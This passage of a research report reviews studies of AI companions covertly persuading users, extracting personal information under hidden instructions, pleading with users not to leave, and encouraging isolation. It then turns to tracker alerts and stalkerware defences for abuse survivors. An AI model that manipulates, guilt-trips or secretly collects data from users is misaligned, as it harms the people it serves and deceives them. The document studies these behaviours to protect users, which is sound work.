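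The effect was weak partly because users seldom received the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

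Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to change people's opinions more. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 of these conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. We can't infer much from such low averages about a companion that makes the same point every night.

Participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary one, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were a little less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. These averages can't show whether a few people realized the chatbot was steering them or many faintly suspected it.

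Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be worse at covert persuasion than many people fear. That seems right for elections, but it is less clear what the result means for Marta, whose companion might have been secretly instructed, by the company or by Paul himself, to make excuses for him. Basic income rarely came up in the experiment, but Marta may talk about Paul every evening, which would give her companion frequent chances to defend him.

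A side experiment by the same team suggests that this matters. In the four weeks before the main test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants and to weigh the pros and cons with others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks on basic income. Three weeks later the effect was still 0.101.

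Marta may also trust her companion more than the participants trusted a research chatbot. After a month of using it for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts, they gave it an average trust score of 3.42 out of 5. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might give it a much higher score. Participants who trusted the chatbot moved further than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

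A companion's claims about Paul are also harder for Marta to check than a claim about basic income is for a voter. The voter can check the news, but Marta can't look up whether something Paul said last night was cruel. She could ask a friend, if Paul hasn't driven her friends away. The researchers also limited their chatbot to one passing mention per relevant conversation, while a companion could tell Marta that it was worried about her or hurt by what she had said.

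Other differences would make Marta harder to influence. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas Marta has lived with Paul and seen how he behaves. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than ordinary use would. And a companion that suddenly began defending Paul might seem out of character. The experiment doesn't show whether a trusted companion would be more persuasive than a neutral assistant, or by how much.

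### Drawing out private information

The evidence on disclosure is stronger. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot simply talked to the user.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
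- The "user-benefits" chatbot answered the user's question before asking for personal details.
- The reciprocal chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

Participants could talk about anything they liked. They knew only that the researchers wanted to understand their experience with the chatbot, and they learned the real purpose afterwards.

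The benign chatbot obtained almost no personal information, and the other three obtained significantly more. The direct and user-benefits versions collected the most, but people noticed what they were doing. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Many gave false details to protect themselves. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of this, mostly by comparing the chats with what participants had told the recruitment site. Of these, 33 came from people who had used the direct or user-benefits version.

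The reciprocal chatbot collected less information but aroused much less suspicion. Participants trusted it about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report giving it false information. One compared the experience to messaging a friend. A few found its stories about other people inauthentic, and one asked why an AI needed to know such things. Anyone who wants to use the information would probably learn more from a few true answers than from many invented ones.

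Conversation also drew personal details from far more people than a form did. In a separate comparison, the researchers asked people to fill in personal details before the chat in return for a more personalised experience. Only 24% gave any, while more than 90% of people who talked to one of the three chatbots designed to extract personal details disclosed some.

This is the clearest demonstration of covert steering. People could see the questions, but not that someone had instructed the chatbot to collect the answers. The reciprocal chatbot's manner is also close to that of a good companion. If Marta's companion asks sympathetically where she would go if she left Paul, she cannot tell whether it is making conversation or following an instruction to find out.

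People outside the company can also write such an instruction. Zhan and colleagues point out that sites such as Character AI let outsiders publish a chatbot just by writing a prompt. The model doesn't have to be advanced, either. The two small models obtained personal information, although less than the larger one, and all three are well behind the models of late 2026.

Participants in the experiment most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income, so it doesn't show that a chatbot can extract someone's most dangerous secrets. Each person spoke to an unfamiliar chatbot once, in a study that took about 20 minutes in total. A companion can ask questions over months, and its memory may affect what people tell it. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared 992 people who asked AI models for advice over five days. Those whose model drew on earlier conversations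 or on a survey about them differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information, although the models had no hidden aim.

### Delaying departure

Brigham and colleagues saw companions plead with users who tried to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested whether such pleas work.

In a test of six popular companion apps, an AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates of 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, so a companion can evidently function without them.

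In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied Jessie's reply, taking the manipulative replies from the real apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
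| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says they are leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer, but even the most effective one added only about 80 seconds. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, looks large because people who got the friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing after it.

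The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening. Enjoyment explained none of the extra time. Curiosity explained much of it after the "one more thing" message, and some people answered the other tactics because they were angry.

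The "one more thing" message worked without a long relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it was as effective after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

People can recognise these tactics, but they don't always object to them. When 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Their stated intention to quit the app, on a 100-point scale, was 46 after the neutral goodbye and 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm. After the "one more thing" message it was 43, no different from the neutral goodbye. A company that tested different goodbyes and tracked cancellations might well choose that message, because it kept people longest and annoyed them least.

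These experiments leave out much of what happens in real use. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they may have had nowhere else to be. They had also just met Jessie, so the results can't show how someone would respond to a companion they loved, or whether they would come back more often.

It is also unclear why real companions behave this way. A company may have deliberately written instructions for it, or training may have produced the behavior. If nobody intended the effect, it is still manipulative, but it isn't covert steering.

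An extra 80 seconds will rarely matter on its own. It would matter to Marta if a companion persuaded her to put off leaving Paul for another month, but a delayed goodbye in a chat is very weak evidence that a companion could do that.

### Cutting users off from other people

The evidence on isolation comes mostly from conversation records. These show what companions and users wrote to each other, but it is hard to tell from them what the companion caused.

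*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) examined 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that users posted as screenshots on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. It classed 29% of them as containing harmful behaviour by the companion. Control made up 6.2% of the harmful cases and manipulation 3.5%. In one example, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, giving as its reason that the user wanted to spend more time with it. Other companions acted jealous when users talked about the people in their lives.

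Together, control and manipulation appeared in just under 3% of the excerpts. That isn't the rate in ordinary use, because people tend to post strange or upsetting moments. But a user whom a companion had drawn away from friends might not notice anything odd to post. The excerpts also don't show what happened next, such as whether the user left work early.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined longer records donated by adult users of Character AI and Replika. Excluding role-play left 114 transcripts from 110 people, and 63.2% of the transcripts contained at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance. That is a low threshold, because many people would consider the most common behaviours, treating the companion as someone with a life of its own and sharing private experiences, to be normal use of a companion.

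Signs of isolation were much rarer. In five transcripts a user expressed no need to talk to other people, and the researchers found only one in which the companion had displaced a human relationship. They found some kind of harm connected to the companion in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%, most often negative emotions or dependency. Overreliance and harm often appeared together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

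In one of the 12 cases, a woman with serious family problems confided in a companion called Lexa, which encouraged her to seek human support. She followed its advice to open up to others and said that it had helped her. She also told Lexa that she would always love it. A companion that can persuade someone to talk to her friends might also be able to persuade her not to, but a single transcript can't show that she opened up because of Lexa's advice.

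The largest dataset comes from Claude, a general assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads a person to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, using an AI model to rate each conversation.

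Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way. In some, Claude called the user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote messages to partners and relatives, which users sent and then regretted.

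The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back to say so.

Nothing in the analysis suggests that anyone had told Claude to push users in a particular direction. Users asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, so user ratings would be a poor way to spot the problem.

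The analysis also doesn't reliably show whether Claude's advice was good. If Claude told Marta that Paul was abusive and that she must leave, the conversation could count as disempowering even though Claude was right about him. She might need to hear that his behaviour was abusive, but she would still need to decide for herself when and how to leave safely.

People who seemed more attached to Claude or more dependent on it had higher rates of disempowerment. Attachment may make people easier to influence, but a crisis may also lead someone both to cling to a chatbot and to defer to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study, also leaves the direction of cause unclear. By the end, people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their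 starting levels. But they chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may have chatted more.

On average, participants in that study became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, with no comparison group that went without one, so a holiday or a change of season might explain both changes. In the week-long loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also fell in the control group, so only part of the improvement among companion users could be due to the companion.

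A companion could plausibly isolate its user. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion that acts jealous might discourage its user from seeing other people, and that companies may give companions harmful traits by training them to maximise engagement. They present these as hypotheses for others to test.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether a companion can isolate someone covertly, researchers would need to give a hidden goal to companions that people already trust and measure what those people do outside the chat. They could recruit people who had used a companion for several months and randomly assign half of them to a version secretly instructed to discourage friendships. Participants could record whom they saw each week and, at the end, say what they thought the companion had been trying to do.

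Researchers could have the companion encourage people to see their friends more often, since it would be wrong to isolate them for research. Participants could agree in advance to a hidden instruction and learn what it was afterwards. If months of encouragement changed nothing, that would be some reason to worry less about isolation, though not a conclusive one, since it may be easier to persuade someone to stay at home than to go out.

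Researchers have already run trials of roughly this kind. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to AI models that varied in how hard they tried to form a relationship. Participants had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika with another activity for three weeks and looked at people's relationships with others. Both trials tested companionship itself, and neither used a companion with a secret aim.

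Even a good trial would probably exclude people who live with a controlling partner, because taking part could put them in danger. These people might be easier to influence than other users if they have few people to talk to, but they might also recognise the tactics sooner. After the goodbye experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if they left.

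## Do warnings and disclosure protect users?

If Paul has rewritten Marta's companion so that it makes excuses for him, most of the messages that count as "disclosure" wouldn't mention him. The obvious remedy is to tell Marta what he did, which would take the company little effort and leave the decision to her.

| Disclosure | Threat it addresses | What Marta still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| AI label: the companion is software | Mistaking the companion for a person | Who reads her chats, and who wrote the companion's instructions |
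| Data notice: what the company collects, keeps and shares | Collection, sharing or sale by the deployer | Whether Paul is signed in |
| Access notice: which person or device has read or changed this companion | A partner or intruder, and the deployer if it has to announce its own changes | What the reader did with the information |

An AI label can correct the belief that a character is human, which some characters claim to be when users ask. It offers much less protection against covert steering. The members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI clearly know they are talking to AI, and many are deeply attached to it. The participants in Zhan and colleagues' experiment also knew they were using a chatbot, but they didn't know that someone had instructed it to collect their details.

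Data notices describe what the company running the companion does with users' data. If Marta reads that the company keeps her messages for two years, she may decide not to mention her savings. But a notice can go out of date, as happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. A notice may also list suppliers, authorities and a future buyer among those who could see her messages, but it won't list Paul, because the company treats anyone with the right password as the user.

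Only an access notice would show a user that a device called "Paul's tablet" had opened her chats at 11 p.m. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a notice on an AI companion. The closest tested precedent is the alert a phone shows when someone may have hidden a location tracker in its owner's belongings.

### What companion laws require

California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a clear notice that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. An adult using an app called "AI Girlfriend" might therefore get no notice. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. Companies must also warn that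 companions may not suit some minors, and publish their procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts.

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers adults more fully. The company has to tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human. It has to do this at the start of an interaction (though it needn't do so more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. This law is separate from New York's October 2026 law on under-18s.

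Many people won't see the three-hour reminders, since even Character AI's customers, who typically spend two hours a day on it, would stop before one was due. They would at least see New York's opening notice.

Neither law requires an access notice. A company could comply with the disclosure rules in both states while Paul read every message and rewrote the companion's backstory.

No published study seems to have examined whether either law has changed what users believe or do. Brigham and colleagues recorded the apps before California's law took effect, so their count of AI labels can't show what the law changed. California will require annual reports from July 2027, but these will cover crisis referrals and procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, not whether users noticed a label or benefited from it.

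### How a phone recognises a hidden tracker

An AirTag is a coin-sized tracker that Apple sells for finding lost keys and bags. It has no satellite receiver, so it relies on nearby Apple devices to pick up its Bluetooth signal and report their own location, which the AirTag's owner can look up. This also works if the owner has hidden the AirTag in someone else's coat.

A phone can't detect the intentions of a tracker's owner, so it looks for a tracker that is away from its owner but keeps moving with the person carrying the phone. Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022), in *AirGuard*, worked out how iPhones did this by examining Apple's software and its logs. Every two to five minutes, the iPhone checked the trackers it had recently detected. By default, it marked a tracker as suspicious if the tracker had travelled with the user for at least 10 minutes and 840 metres, and the user seemed to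 be walking or driving. A separate check looked for trackers that had been present at two places the user visited in succession.

After marking a tracker as suspicious, the iPhone generally waited until the user got home before showing an alert, which could take hours if the user stayed out. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that Apple wanted to avoid false alarms. Someone sitting on a train beside a stranger's tagged luggage, for example, is also moving with an unfamiliar tracker.

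Android users had no automatic protection from Apple at the time. Apple's app for them, released eight months after the AirTag, searched for trackers only when the user asked it to. Heinrich and colleagues therefore built AirGuard, a free Android app that scanned in the background. It sent an alert once it had detected the same tracker at least three times, over at least 30 minutes and 400 metres. They compared it with an iPhone:

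| Where the AirTag was | Time until the iPhone's alert | Time until AirGuard's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Coat pocket | 1 hour 45 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Backpack | 4 hours 14 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Car | No alert | 4 hours 18 minutes |

AirGuard's developers ran this comparison themselves, apparently only once for each hiding place. Both systems have changed since, so the times are out of date, but they still show that how soon people are warned depends heavily on the rule for triggering an alert. Alerting people sooner gives them more time to act but also causes more false alarms.

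### Missed and late alerts

Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz ran a larger test for *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?* (2024). They gave AirTags to 50 people at their research institute, half with iPhones and half with Android phones, and asked them to carry the tracker for two days or until an alert appeared. The participants knew what they were carrying, and the researchers first checked that each phone's settings allowed alerts.

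All 25 iPhones produced an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android phones did. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, since both companies keep their methods secret, and the phone's model and software version didn't predict which Android phones would fail. Real results would probably be worse, because many participants had turned off Bluetooth or location services for unrelated reasons and would have had no alert if their settings hadn't been checked. But the phones ran software from 2023 or earlier, so Android alerts may well have improved since then.

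The alerts also came late. The median wait was 4 hours on iPhones and 4.5 hours on the Android phones that gave an alert, and most people were already home by then. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (Ibrahim, Varvello and colleagues, 2023) shows what a stalker could learn in that time. Four volunteers carried trackers through 20 cities, and after a delay of one hour the reported locations were enough to retrace half of their movements to within 10 metres.

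The delay is much more dangerous for a woman who has moved out than for one who still lives with her husband, because her new address may be what her ex-husband is trying to find.

A tracker reveals more each day, so even a late alert can help the user stop further tracking. A late alert that a partner has read the user's companion chats would help less, because he can read the most important message in a minute and the alert can't undo that. If he has edited the companion, a notice could still be useful after a day or two, since the edit would go on affecting what the companion said.

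### False alarms

In *Please Unstalk Me*, Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick (2024) studied AirGuard in everyday use. By then, the app's stricter default rule required it to detect a tracker at three separate places over at least 60 minutes before sending an alert. During two weeks in November 2023, it sent 19,584 alerts to 1,986 of the 14,739 users who shared their data. Users opened 799 of the alerts, or about 4%.

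Most of the alerts were probably false. Nearly three-quarters came from Tile trackers, which didn't signal whether their owner was nearby. If a user saw a colleague at the office and later at the supermarket, the app would treat the Tile on the colleague's keys as a tracker that had followed the user. Users marked only 194 alerts as false alarms, but the researchers suspect that people ignored many others. Over the same two weeks, users reported finding 12 trackers, ten in cars and two in backpacks. Only the Android version let them report this, and reporting was voluntary, so the true number could be higher.

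The researchers also surveyed 5,253 people, nearly all of them AirGuard users. About 20% said false alarms would make them feel anxious or unsafe, rising to 28% among people who had been stalked before. Most (65%) said false alarms wouldn't affect them, and some preferred extra alarms to a missed tracker. Users generally felt safer since discovering the app, and only 1.5% felt less safe. But they had chosen to install it, and feeling safer doesn't show that the app protected them.

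False alarms could be a worse problem for companions. Users edit their companions often, since that is part of the fun. If Marta gets a notice whenever she adds a hobby to her companion's backstory, she may have stopped reading the notices by the time Paul adds something.

### What people do after an alert

*AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection* (Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues, 2025) examined how people react to unexpected alerts. The researchers gave 19 people a disguised AirTag and told them the study was about activity tracking. They set up the trackers so that they themselves couldn't see anyone's location. Most participants received an alert within a day, and many ignored it entirely.

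The alert's wording was part of the problem. It was headed "AirTag Found Moving With You" and added that the owner could look up its location. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) points out that the alert never stated the danger, so people had to know what an AirTag was and work out the danger themselves. One participant talked about switching off their phone for protection, which would have left the tracker working. People who understood the technology were more likely to make the tracker play a sound and then think about disabling it.

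Even finding the tracker was hard. When the researchers hid an AirTag in a car boot and asked participants to look for it, some couldn't tell whether the "Play Sound" button would play a sound on the tracker or on their phone, and many struggled to hear the faint chirp.

Removing the battery from a tracker isn't always the best choice for the person who finds it. Heinrich and colleagues cite interviews with abused people, some of whom left an AirTag running in a known place so that the abuser would think it was still with them. Destroying a tracker can also destroy evidence. Someone whose AI companion has been edited might likewise want to leave the edit alone for a while, and a notice with one large "Undo" button would push her to reverse it immediately.

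The tracker studies measured whether alerts arrived and how people understood them. None followed abused people over time to find out whether alerts made them safer.

### The shared standard

For the first few years, protection from unwanted trackers depended on a person's phone and the tracker's manufacturer. In 2023 Apple and Google proposed a common specification, which one supporter hoped would "decrease the burden on survivors in detecting unwanted trackers". A year later the companies introduced alerts on iPhones and Android phones that work regardless of which system the tracker is paired with, according to the announcement quoted in *Unwanted Tracking Alerts in iOS and Android*.

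The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is trying to turn this work into a formal standard called Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (DULT). The charter in the IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)* requires the group to work with experts on gender-based violence and analyse the threats before it publishes the protocol. The group aimed to submit the protocol by July 2025 but missed that date. In April 2026 the IETF listed both protocol drafts as expired. Drafts expire automatically after six months without an update, so this indicates delay rather than abandonment. Engineers at Apple and Google updated their original specification in June 2026 (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, 2026).

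The group's threat model is further along, and its latest version came out in August. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), co-written by Lowell of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, recommends letting people adjust how sensitive their alerts are, since someone may want more warnings in a dangerous month and fewer when the warnings are only making her anxious. It also suggests grading alerts by confidence. A tracker the phone detected briefly might produce a mild note, while one that had followed the user persistently would produce an urgent warning.

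The proposal from Delano and colleagues most relevant to AI companions is a log of who has looked up a tracker's location. An entry might read "User B viewed the location of Accessory X at [time]", and the tracker's owner couldn't easily delete it. The log would show a woman whether someone was using her own tracker to follow her. They add that it mustn't become another means of surveillance. These proposals rest on the judgement of engineers and practitioners, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a log helps abused people.

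Delano and colleagues also say that their threat model probably doesn't apply to cloud service accounts. A companion account is one of these. A phone can recognise a hidden AirTag as unfamiliar because it belongs to someone else. But Paul uses the same account as Marta, so his activity may look exactly like hers.

### A notice for a changed companion

The following notice is an inference from the tracker evidence. Nobody has tested it, with abused people or anyone else.

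> Someone changed how your companion talks to you. The change came from "Paul's tablet" on Tuesday at 11:40 p.m. and added instructions about a person in your life. If this wasn't you, someone else can probably read your chats. They may also see this notice and anything you change back. You don't have to do anything now. If you want to see the change or get advice, it may be safer to use a device that nobody else can check.

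The opening sentence states the problem without naming a product feature, because the AirTag alert confused people who didn't know what an AirTag was. Users can understand the notice without opening it, since AirGuard's users opened few of their alerts. To limit false alarms, the app would send the notice only when a change comes from an unfamiliar device or affects what the companion says about real people. The notice has no "Undo" button because undoing the edit could alert Paul, and Marta may want a copy of what he wrote.

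If Paul edited the companion from his own tablet, an email about the change would go to him, so the notice would have to appear inside the app when Marta next opened a chat. It shouldn't appear on her locked screen, where he might see it first. The app would also have to show it separately on each device, or Paul could clear it from her phone by dismissing it on his tablet. With those precautions, Marta would have a fair chance of seeing it.

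The notice works much less well if Paul picks up Marta's phone while she is asleep. The app would detect her usual device and perhaps her usual passcode, so the notice could show only that someone had changed the companion "on this phone at 2:10 a.m." Paul could read and close it within seconds. Showing it again the next day would give Marta another chance to see it, and she might realize from the time that she hadn't made the change. If Paul made the change at seven in the evening, she might decide that she had made it and forgotten, particularly if he told her so. A permanent record of the exact words would help, because she could see that she would never have written them.

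An app that limits false alarms by warning mainly about changes from unfamiliar devices would be least likely to warn Marta about a partner using her own phone, because changes made from it look routine. Also warning her about every change to what the companion says about real people would catch some of his edits, but it would notify her whenever she wrote about her sister, too.

If Paul only read the chats, this notice would never appear. The app could list each time someone opened them, but if he read them on Marta's phone, his visits would be mixed in with hers.

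The notices could also put Marta in danger. If she removed Paul's instructions, the app would record another change to the companion and might notify his tablet. The company could send notices only to the person the companion is meant for, but it would have to know who that is. It could ask when someone opens an account, but Paul opened this one, so he would be the one answering.

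## Does locking out an abuser work?

Once Marta knows that Paul can read her companion chats, she may want to lock him out. She could remove spying software from her phone, change her passwords or move to an account he can't open. Several of these measures work technically, but nobody appears to have measured whether they make abused people safer. People who work with survivors warn that cutting off an abuser at the wrong moment can provoke him.

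### Detecting stalkerware

Antivirus software looks mainly for programs that are malicious in themselves, but a man may track his wife with an ordinary family locator app. In 2018 Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues found 40 apps in Google's Play Store that claimed to detect spyware. They loaded a phone with apps that abusers use for surveillance, tested the detectors on it one at a time, and recorded what each one flagged. Their slides, *The Spyware Used in IPV* (intimate partner violence), report that none of the detectors was adequate, because they didn't flag dual-use apps as a threat.

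A detector that flagged every dual-use app would raise false alarms for families who had willingly agreed to share their locations. Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues identified 854 dual-use apps after collecting more than 51,000 apps from the Play Store (*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, 2022). Chatterjee and colleagues expect such apps to stay in the stores, so a useful tool would have to ask the phone's owner whether she knows about each app and wants it.

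Android security products have become better at detecting dedicated stalkerware. In September 2025, the testing firm AV-Comparatives and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tested 13 products against 17 stalkerware apps. Malwarebytes found all 17, and Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky and McAfee each missed one (EFF, 2025). In the 2021 test, one product also found every app, but the next best found only 80–85%.

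A good score may not last. G Data, the winner in 2021, found only 65% of the stalkerware apps in 2025, according to CyberInsider's *Android's default security tool fails to detect most stalkerware apps* (2025). Play Protect, the default protection on many Android phones, did worst at 53%. EFF says some stalkerware comes with instructions for switching off Play Protect's detection. If Paul had followed them on Marta's phone, Play Protect might find nothing.

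The testers found fewer distinct products than in earlier years, when they used 20. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) suggests that regulators may have had some effect, or that people who want to track a partner are switching to Bluetooth trackers. Demand for spyware is still strong. The Strategist's *Digitally watched without consent* (2026) says news emerged in April 2026 that thousands of men had joined Telegram groups to buy spyware to monitor their partners.

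AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025) recommends that products that find stalkerware notify the user through a secure channel and let her make an informed choice about removal, because deleting the app may alert the abuser. The firm also criticised generic labels. Marta wouldn't learn from a warning about an "unwanted program" that someone was watching her.

These tests cover only software on the victim's phone. Paul reads Marta's chats on his own tablet, through the account he opened, so even a perfect scanner would find nothing on her phone.

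### Android's restrictions

A phone's operating system can also limit what any app can do, whether or not a scanner recognises it. Over the past decade Google has added many of these limits to Android, largely to protect privacy. *Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) examined whether these limits had hampered stalkerware.

The researchers obtained 8,428 samples that the Coalition Against Stalkerware had collected up to December 2022. They couldn't convert seven into readable code, which left 8,421 samples of 3,143 distinct apps. They searched the code for the permissions and system functions that each kind of spying requires. To check the results, they ran apps on simulated phones and used a separate tool to trace how data flowed through 50 of the apps.

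About 91% of the samples could track location, 70% could read text messages and 54% could collect call records. About 43% took periodic screenshots, which can capture a companion chat no matter how well the company encrypts it.

An app usually declares the Android version its developer built it for. If a new version had made some kind of spying impossible, apps built for that version should have stopped offering it, but Jadhav and colleagues found no capability that had disappeared.

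| Android version | Change | Why it did little to stop stalkerware |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Restricts what apps do in the background, to save battery | The person installing the app can exempt it |
| 9 | Puts call records behind their own group of permissions | The person installing the app can grant them |
| 10 | Lets users share their location only while an app is open | The person installing the app can choose constant access instead |
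| 11 | Adds one-time permissions, withdraws permissions from unused apps and narrows access to phone numbers | 136 of the 335 samples built for Android 11 or later still collected call records |
| 12 | Shows an icon when an app uses the camera or microphone, and suspends unused apps | Unclear, since only 44 samples were built for Android 12 or 13 |

The main cause is that the abuser is often holding the phone when Android asks for permission. The permission system is designed on the assumption that whoever taps "allow" is the person the app will affect. Of the samples, 765 did no spying themselves but guided an abuser through installing another app, with advice for the particular version of Android. Another 3,716 prompted the person installing them to make sure the phone was "rooted", meaning someone had removed its built-in limits on what apps can reach.

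Google also has reasons not to close every gap. It wants old apps to keep working on new phones, and only 650 of the samples were declared as built for Android 10 or later. Some stalkerware uses accessibility services, which read the screen aloud or press buttons for people with disabilities. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group at Google, reports that 78% of smartphone users surveyed in Kenya and 77% in Nigeria used accessibility features, compared with 9% in Japan. Many only enlarged the text, but strict limits could hurt many people who depend on accessibility services.

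The Android study has two important limits. Examining an app's code can show that it tries to record calls but not that it succeeds on every phone, and testing on simulated phones only partly resolves this. The research also predates Android 14, which brought stricter controls on accessibility services for apps from outside the official store, and Jadhav and colleagues expect those controls to have a significant impact. Their results are a poor guide to what stalkerware can do on a phone sold in 2026, though an abuser who has the phone in hand can still approve anything its owner could.

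An older restriction seems to have worked better. Android 8 limited background apps to a few location updates an hour, and Jadhav and colleagues credit this limit with curbing real-time tracking, although some apps can still collect locations in batches. They also suggest that Android could wait before giving an app constant access, or let the owner supply the app with old or approximate locations.

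A delay might stop someone who has the phone for five minutes, but a husband can usually come back the next day. A companion app could use a similar delay, blocking a newly added device from old chats for two days. That would give Marta time to notice a stranger's device, but it wouldn't help against Paul's tablet, which has been connected since he created the account.

### Visiting a technology clinic

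Some survivors can get help in person. Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, describe a service they set up at New York City's Family Justice Centers. They refined it with 56 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, and then saw 44 clients over six months. A consultation lasted between half an hour and two hours:

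1. A professional who knew the client's history referred her to the consultants.
2. The client explained what worried her most. The consultants used a questionnaire to remember things she hadn't mentioned, such as whether her children took their tablets on visits to the abuser.
3. They drew a "technograph", a map of her devices, accounts and family members, to find indirect routes to her data. A child's phone, for example, might be able to approve a login to her account.
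4. With her permission, they scanned her phones for risky apps and went through her account settings by hand. She had to take part, because often only she could say which of the listed devices was his.
5. They explained what they had found and discussed what she could do. They urged her to plan for her safety with a professional before changing anything.

The consultants found security problems for 23 of the 44 clients. Fourteen had passwords that the abuser knew or could guess, and 12 had accounts that showed unfamiliar devices or ones they recognised as his. Four still shared a family phone plan with him or had a plan he paid for. Only three had possible spyware.

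Even those three don't seem to have had dedicated stalkerware on their phones. Of the 79 apps the scanner flagged across 75 devices, 18 were false alarms and 61 were dual-use. Clients recognised all the dual-use apps except one, which controlled a home camera system. The other two cases were extensions in a laptop's browser.

This balance suggests that designers of companions should worry more about account access than about spyware. But it may understate how common spyware is among people in Marta's position. All but one of the clients had left the abuser, and most had since changed or reset their devices, which would usually have removed any spyware. In most cases, the consultants also couldn't prove that the weakness they found explained what the abuser knew.

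Nineteen clients had no detectable problem, and many left visibly relieved. Two others left with concerns nobody could explain. The centres asked for more consultations and knew of no client who had suffered retaliation, though clients might not have reported it. Havron and colleagues didn't follow clients over time, and call for research on whether the consultations reduce account break-ins and improve clients' lives.

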